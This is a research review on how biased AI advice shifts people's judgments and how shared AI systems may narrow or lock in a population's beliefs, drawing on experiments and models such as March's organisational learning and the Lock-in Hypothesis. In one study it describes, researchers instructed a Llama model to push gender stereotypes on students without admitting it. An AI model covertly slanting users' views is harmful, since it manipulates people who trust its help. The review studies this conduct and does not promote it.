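Fifty people saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants gave that answer 53 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent in the first block of trials and 52 percent after that.

Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad. The network classified 65 percent of the sets as more sad. Its design doesn't explain this bias amplification, because the same network was 96 percent accurate and almost unbiased when trained on correct labels.

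The likely cause was noise in the participants' answers, which were right only 63 percent of the time and so were a poor guide to what a sad set looks like. To test this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on other sets of labels that had the same small excess of "more sad" answers but different amounts of noise.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
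|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight excess | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last row is the easiest to explain. When labels are random, nothing in a picture helps to predict its label. A network that says "more sad" for a share q of the sets will match the labels in

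0.53q + 0.47(1 − q) = 0.47 + 0.06q

of cases. If it copies the labels' proportions (q = 0.53), it matches 50.2 percent of them. If it always says "more sad", it matches 53 percent. Training rewards matches, so the network learns to give the commoner answer every time.

People's answers fall between these extremes. Suppose 35 of 100 sets are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are too close to call, and people call 60 percent of the close ones sad. They will say "more sad" 53 times (35 + 18). A network that can't tell the close sets apart will match people's answers most often by calling all 30 sad, for a total of 65. Although these numbers are invented to match the experiment, and the participants' real errors were more scattered, they show how a network can exaggerate a bias just by making its best guess about each case.

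### From the network to people

Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" for 49.9 percent of them. They then judged 300 more. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change their minds. Glickman and Sharot counted only the answers given before people saw the network's, so copying its advice on the same set could not affect the result. The share of "more sad" answers averaged 56.3 percent, rising from 50.7 percent in the first block to 61.4 percent in the last.

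The bias did not grow when people took the network's place. A group that had studied the first participants' answers judged 54.8 percent of new sets "more sad", about the same as the people they had learned from. When 50 others worked with this group's answers, they said "more sad" 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent beforehand, and the share did not clearly rise over time.

This comparison changed two things at once, because the network's answers were more biased and participants knew those answers came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups of 50 with the labels swapped. The table shows how much the average share of "more sad" answers rose from each group's starting level.

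| Source of the answers | Participants believed it was an AI | Participants believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| The network | +6.4 points | +3.9 points |
| People | +2.5 points | +0.9 points |

The network's answers increased participants' bias more than people's answers did, whether the answers were labelled as coming from an AI or a person. The effect of the label itself is less certain. It was not statistically significant over the whole session, but bias grew faster when participants thought they were working with an AI.

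The label had a much larger effect on whether people took advice. When people thought an AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 32 percent of the time, whether the advice actually came from the network or from other people. When they thought a person disagreed, they changed it 17 percent of the time if the advice came from the network and 11 percent if it came from people.

The network's answers had an excess of about 15 points and the human partners' answers only about 5, so participants who worked with people had much less bias to learn. These results therefore don't show that people learn less readily from other people than from AI. A fairer test would use human partners as biased as the network.

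### Accurate and biased advice

People can learn to be more accurate from an AI in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving right. They then decided how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate before seeing it. Each person worked with three algorithms. One was always right, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors about as large as the biased one's.

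With the accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The noisy one had no clear effect. In follow-up experiments with a single algorithm, both the gain in accuracy and the bias grew from block to block.

People underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. They rated its influence similarly to the noisy algorithm's, although of the two, only the biased one had shifted their estimates. They also reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, whereas Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two were equally influential. The comparison with the noisy algorithm is simpler evidence, because that calculation has to put a change in accuracy and a change in bias on the same scale.

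In an experiment with 1,364 participants, people who saw a language model's answers and its stated confidence also appeared to become much more confident in their own answers (*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, 2025).

### Who looks like a financial manager

In their third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up only 44 percent of financial managers.

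One hundred people looked at sets of six faces, a man and a woman from each of the white, Asian and Black groups, and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then saw 100 screens of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, for 1.5 seconds each, while the others saw abstract patterns. The people who saw the generated managers chose white men 32.4 percent of the time before and 38.2 percent after, while the rate in the other group went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

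The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), and a follow-up experiment gave the same result. But the question has no definite right answer, so the result shows that people's choices changed, not that they made more errors. Participants answered soon after seeing the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

### When the AI is switched off

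Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had already tested whether people keep an AI's bias when they work without it. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue containing dark and light cells. The rule was simple. For half of the participants, for example, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples, but was always wrong about the ten with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light.

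In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI misclassified 35 percent of these ten samples, while those who worked without it misclassified 6 percent. When everyone then classified new samples alone, people who had used the AI still got 18 percent of this kind wrong, compared with 5 percent for the others. The bias also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never given advice. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five of these samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 for the others.

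People who practised alone first were still misled by the AI. In another experiment, participants who began without the AI misclassified 7 percent of the problem samples, then 37 percent once they had its advice. Those who began with the AI misclassified 37 percent, then 33 percent once its advice was removed. Participants made these errors even though 81 percent of them said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

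Vicente and Matute call this a long-term influence, although the unassisted phase came in the same session. The experiments show that people can keep a bias for some minutes after the advice stops, but not whether they would still have it the next day.

### Do warnings help?

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings with almost the same task. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 percent were correct, and the rest read neither. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

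| Experiment | What participants had | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | AI, no information | 29% | 19% |
| | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI, no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| | AI, general warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
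| | No AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

Warned participants made fewer errors in every comparison, but several of the differences could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the groups did not clearly differ once the AI was off. The second experiment gave the best evidence that a warning helps, as warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones in both phases.

In the third experiment, the warning barely helped while the AI was on. Once it was off, unwarned participants still made clearly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked. But testing that requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not clearly differ. In the first two experiments, warnings also made no clear difference to how people classified the samples with equal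 numbers of cells.

People who are warned that an AI is sometimes wrong still don't learn which cases it gets wrong. They would learn this from feedback on outcomes, which might therefore protect them better than a warning.

### Writing and hiring with language models

Experiments with writing assistants have found similar effects on opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

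*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. People's attitudes moved towards the position that the autocomplete suggestions favoured. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift. Warnings did worse here than in Vicente and Matute's work, perhaps because people can't check an opinion against a rule as they can a tissue sample.

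In a study of gender stereotypes, *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The male and female versions of the biography differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, while others used a Llama model instructed either to ignore gender or to follow stereotypes without admitting it. A classifier then counted sentences about achievement, independence and pursuing goals.

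| Assistance | Such sentences in essays about men | In essays about women | Essays recommending a job typical of the person's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Neutral model | 68% | 64% | 39% |
| Biased model | 72% | 48% | 71% |

None of the students with the biased model reported anything unusual about its suggestions. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the neutral model may have reduced stereotyping, but the results of students who used it did not clearly differ from those of students without AI. The neutral model was also slanted, since about 60 percent of essays written with it recommended a typically male job, whether the subject was a man or a woman.

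The biased model clearly affected the students' essays, but Hossain and colleagues did not ask them to write a second essay without the model, so the experiment can't show whether the students had learned the stereotype.

In 2025 Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI advice that favoured some racial groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that people followed even moderately biased advice up to 90 percent of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that without AI they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. The study shows that biased advice can strongly affect people's decisions while they have it, but not whether they would keep favouring the same groups afterwards.

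Some studies have found that bias did not transfer from AI to people, or that the transfer had limits. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues in which AI help with peer reviews introduced no gender bias, probably because the assistant's suggestions contained none. They also cite *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which found that stories remained stereotypical even when predictive text suggested anti-stereotypical words. An assistant with the opposite bias may therefore do little to correct people's own biases.

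### Whether the loop closes

Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop with a "snowball effect", but their experiments don't complete the loop. They trained the network on one group's answers and had it influence a second group, without then training a new network on the second group's answers. In the dot experiment, they programmed the algorithms' errors themselves. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, the model learned nothing from the participants.

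Another round might not make the bias much worse. In the invented example with 30 close sets, suppose people influenced by the network now call 26 of them sad, for a total of 61. A second network trained on their answers would still call all 30 sad and reach 65, the same total as the first. The bias would grow further only if people began to misjudge clear cases too, or if their answers became noisier. Including answers from people working alone would reduce the bias, since both groups in the face experiment lost their initial bias with practice.

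*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) states that biases compound from one generation of models to the next. It cites evidence that many biases are stronger in newer models and that people adopt an AI's preferences. Neither finding shows that people influenced by older models caused the bias in newer ones.

At least one important bias, in hiring, has not simply compounded. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with paired résumés in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found that the direction of bias had reversed across model generations, for both race and gender. Something other than a self-reinforcing loop must have had a stronger influence, perhaps a change in how developers train their models.

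The missing step is still plausible, because developers often have people check labels suggested by an AI and then train models on the result. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of checking by having 2,784 people review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. When participants had to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the choice of reviewers can affect how much of one model's bias reaches the next.

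Outside the laboratory, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for language models' influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Across 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the site's forecasts moved towards those of language models. They also moved towards the true outcomes, which could explain the shift. After allowing for that, the estimated pull towards the models was 0.023, where 1 would mean moving all the way to the models' forecasts. The 95 percent interval, from −0.027 to 0.073, includes zero.

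This is weak evidence that no influence exists. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models' advice. Spiro compared forecasts from before the launch with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long, and used models released later to represent AI advice. A study of more recent forecasts by less expert people would be a better test.

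## What shared AI does to the beliefs of a population

If one person picks up a mistake from an AI system, a friend or colleague can correct it, but this is less likely if that other person has consulted the same system. Researchers therefore also study how a widely used AI affects the beliefs of a whole population, and what happens when the AI then learns from that population.

### March's model of an organisation

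Organisations had a similar problem long before chatbots, because members learn from an organisation's rules and customs and also change them. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, called this mutual learning and simulated it on a computer.

Reality in the simulation consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of 50 members has a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organisation also has a code, its official set of beliefs, which begins with no opinion on anything. Two things happen in each round:

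1. Where the code has an opinion that a member doesn't share, the member adopts it with probability p₁.
2. The code learns from the members whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, it switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree.

For example, if five better-informed members disagree with the code, two agree and p₂ is 0.5, the code has an 87.5 percent chance of switching (1 − 0.5³). Nobody observes reality directly, so knowledge improves only through copying. Eventually all members share the code's beliefs, including any false ones, and those beliefs stop changing.

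The organisation ends up better informed when its members learn slowly from the code. Fast learners gain at first, because the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can learn only from people whose beliefs differ from its own, and fast learners soon adopt its beliefs, even where theirs were right. March got the best results when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast ones got most of the benefit, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly.

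New members can also provide disagreement. When members learned quickly, replacing some of them improved the code, even though the newcomers knew less than the people they replaced. Turnover mattered most when reality changed. In one simulation, each fact had a 2 percent chance of reversing in each round. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance. Replacing about a tenth of the members in each round prevented this decline.

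A shared AI resembles March's code, since many people learn from it and it learns from many people. March's results therefore suggest that users who are slow to accept an AI's answers can benefit everyone else. But March's code learns only from members who know more than it does, and AI developers usually can't tell which users know more than the AI. Users' ratings are a poor substitute because they measure what people like. Tests of computer code and checks of proofs are closer to March's assumption. Newcomers who have grown up with the AI may also help less than newcomers did in the simulation, because March notes that recruits who already resemble the code add much less variety.

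### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked when an AI and its users would settle on a false belief that new evidence no longer corrects. They call this lock-in. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she thinks a factory is polluting the local river, and a later version, trained on conversations like hers, tells her the same thing. If she takes this as independent confirmation, she counts her own suspicion twice.

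In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance and measures how certain the belief is. In each round:

1. The AI and every person take a new measurement, which contains random error.
2. The AI combines its own measurements with everyone's latest beliefs, after multiplying each person's precision by λ₁, its trust in them.
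3. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's latest belief, after multiplying its precision by λ₂, her trust in the AI.

A person combines two beliefs by adding their precisions and averaging their estimates, weighted by precision. For example, her own measurements might suggest 10 with a precision of 1, while the AI's belief is 16 with a precision of 2. If her λ₂ is 0.5, she counts the AI's precision as 1 and ends up with an estimate of 13 and a precision of 2.

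The error is that each side treats the other's belief as new evidence, although it already contains evidence from their earlier exchanges. Suppose one person's measurement has a weight of 1 in her own belief. The AI gives it a weight of λ₁, and each of the N − 1 people then takes it from the AI with a weight of λ₁λ₂. When the AI collects everyone's beliefs again, the measurement comes back with a weight of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × λ₁. Every round trip therefore multiplies the repeated evidence by

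(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, each repetition of a measurement adds less weight than the last. At 0.9, the measurement's total weight approaches ten times that of its first count (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …). Everyone is too certain, but all the measurements end up with the same extra weight, so the estimates still approach the truth.

If the product is above 1, the repetitions grow, and later measurements carry too little weight to overcome the early ones. At 1.1, a measurement taken 50 round trips after the start counts for less than 1 percent as much as one taken at the start (1/1.1⁵⁰). Even if measurements continue forever, all the evidence together has only 11 times the weight of the evidence from the first round trip. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the estimates settle on the exact truth with probability zero. In each of their 15 simulations at 1.1, the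 group became confident of a false value.

### How much trust lock-in requires

With 100 people (N = 101) and both trust values at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. At the threshold, the estimates still approach the truth, but people's certainty grows much faster than the evidence justifies. Raising both trust values to 0.11 increases the product to 1.21 and causes lock-in. Qiu and colleagues conclude that lock-in requires only moderate trust.

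That conclusion depends on how λ₁ changes as the number of users grows. If the AI always gives each person a tenth of full weight, a large enough population needs only a tiny amount of trust in the AI. If the AI averages its users, each person gets a weight of 1/(N − 1), and the size of the population cancels out.

| Number of users | Lock-in if λ₂ is above (λ₁ always 0.1) | Lock-in if λ₂ is above (AI averages its users) |
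|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1 |

With averaging, lock-in happens only if people give the AI's belief more than full weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends.

Real training has features of both cases. A reward model learns about the same score from a thousand judges as from a million, which resembles averaging. But reinforcement learning can exaggerate a majority's preference, so the trained AI may seem far more certain than the people it learned from. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate either trust value for a real system.

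In this model, more evidence doesn't prevent lock-in. Everyone keeps measuring, and the threshold is the same however accurate the measurements are. But the false value may be very close to the truth. If 100 people and the AI take measurements that are typically off by 10, with λ₁ at 0.1 and λ₂ at 0.11, I calculate from the model's equations that they would settle on a value about 0.2 from the truth.

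The greater danger is that the group can no longer correct its beliefs. If the true number later moved by 20, new measurements would show the change but have almost no effect on the group's estimate. An error that most people shared at the start would persist for the same reason.

Qiu and colleagues show that lock-in also occurs when people trust the AI to different degrees and their trust changes over time, provided it changes slowly and the loop keeps amplifying the evidence. Even someone who barely trusts the AI (λ₂ = 0.001) eventually adopts its belief if the others keep the loop going, because the AI's stated certainty grows without limit. The proof doesn't cover people who abruptly stop trusting an AI that claims such certainty, as a real sceptic might.

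People could avoid lock-in and still benefit from the AI if they allowed for the double counting. If they told it only what they had measured themselves, it could give everyone's evidence full weight, and the pooled estimate of 100 people would typically be ten times as accurate as one person's. But few people can separate what they found out themselves from what an AI told them. Developers could help by asking people for their own judgment before showing them the model's. Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people, but leave open how much these would counteract the loop.

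### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano hold opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy read all the opinions and sent back a summary, which the 100 copies treated as expert advice. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

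The convergence is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. Since the same model simulated every participant, its biases may also have made the agents' opinions converge. A comparison with an expert that couldn't see the agents' opinions would have been useful.

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in about 838,000 WildChat conversations over a year and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted variety as high when two randomly chosen concepts were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

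Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downward after each of the three switches to a new model version that the researchers could test, though other measures of variety gave unclear results for one switch. Among the most active 1 percent of users, new versions appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

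New versions may have affected what people talked about without having learned anything from them. A better model attracts different tasks and users, and its answers lead to different follow-up questions. Comparing each active user with their own earlier messages reduces the problem of a changing user base, but not the effects of different tasks and follow-up questions. Variety also tended to rise with use among less active users, perhaps because they discovered new uses for the chatbot, or because people who found it repetitive left.

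People can also discuss a narrower range of topics without holding a narrower range of beliefs. For example, two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments.

### ChatGPT's favourite words

Word choice is easier to trace than belief. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched 737,083 hours of podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous". They kept only conversations that sounded unscripted, because ChatGPT might have written part of a script. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed the same pattern before ChatGPT's release.

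Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly).

Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect directly. In a preregistered experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. People also pick up words from one another, and the experiment doesn't show that they copy chatbots more readily, but a chatbot can spread the same word to millions of people at once.

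Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the expected level (15 percent below it in science and technology podcasts). By then many people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-4o, to free users. Other words, including "boast" and "showcase", stayed more common. So a population can reverse an influence it has noticed, but it is less likely to notice a subtler one.

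### Better ideas that resemble one another

AI can make each person's work more original while making everyone's work more alike. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that researchers often confuse novelty with diversity. Novelty is how much one work differs from earlier ones, and diversity is how much the works in a group differ from each other. If a hundred people ask a chatbot for a story and all get the same unusual plot, each story is novel, but the plots are not diverse.

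One review describes an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Ideas from people without AI were all unique, whereas 94 percent of those developed with ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study, AI assistance made individual short stories more creative but also more similar to one another. A third study found that each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, and that only the group's ideas as a whole became less varied. This is probably because everyone was drawing on the same model.

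AI isn't the only cause of narrowing. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study of four centuries of Go, in which the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining when superhuman programs arrived. The programs caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. On Artbreeder, a website where people modify one another's AI-generated images, users preferred to build on simpler and less novel pictures, so their choices also contributed to the narrowing.

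The experiments on toys and stories also pooled the work of people who never saw each other's ideas. In real populations, people copy, change and reject what others have made, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Groups that mix people and AI

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) set up networks in which stories passed between neighbouring places on a grid of 25. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at each place chose a nearby story and rewrote it. The participants in a network were all people, all copies of GPT-4o, or a mixture of the two. Every network began with the same story, about a man called John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it.

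The AI-only network began with the most varied stories but lost variety as many of them turned to space. People kept John, the cat and the key in their stories. The mixed network began with little variety and ended with the most, apparently because the AI introduced new material and people preserved some of the old. But its stories averaged only 2.3 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.5 for the human network and 3.6 for the AI-only one. Each kind of network ran only once, since its 25 places and 25 rounds account for all 625 of its contributions.

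*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a much larger follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, again found the most variety in mixed networks, this time along with high creativity. People in mixed networks also wrote more varied stories than people who interacted only with each other. Combining GPT and Claude provided some of the same benefit without people.

Whether people or AI systems produce more variety depends on the task. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), people's stories were rated less creative than AI stories but varied much more, whereas Shiiku and colleagues found more variety in the AI stories. This may be because Shiiku and colleagues gave everyone the same complete story, which people tended to stay close to, while the newer study had people write their own stories before revision began. Over two rounds of revision,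 the human stories then lost variety and the AI stories gained a little.

Mixed groups also did best and kept their guesses varied in a guessing task described in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026). Youngblood and colleagues report that AI agents working without people settled on a single strategy in 99 percent of rounds, whereas people explored more widely. This fits March's finding that a group benefits from members who don't all learn in the same way.

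Mixing people and AI had a different effect on opinions. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used a similar grid to pass on statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, participants chose the statement their group would most likely accept and reworded it. The AI participants were copies of Grok. The researchers scored each statement as 1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral or mixed). The variance of these scores, their measure of polarisation, began at about 0.99.

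| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Final correlation between neighbours' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half Grok | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network polarised least, at 0.20, but this was a single run and could easily be chance. Judging by the spread of the Grok-only results, single runs typically differed from their average by about 0.3. The instructions also encouraged agreement. When Grok agents gave their own opinions instead of looking for common ground, their final polarisation averaged 0.57.

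Less polarisation is also not always better. In the mixed network, the statements denying that red meat causes disease disappeared. This corrected an error if the statements were wrong, but if they were right, the group lost the people who could have corrected everyone else. Gaubert and colleagues measured how far opinions converged, but not whether they became more accurate.
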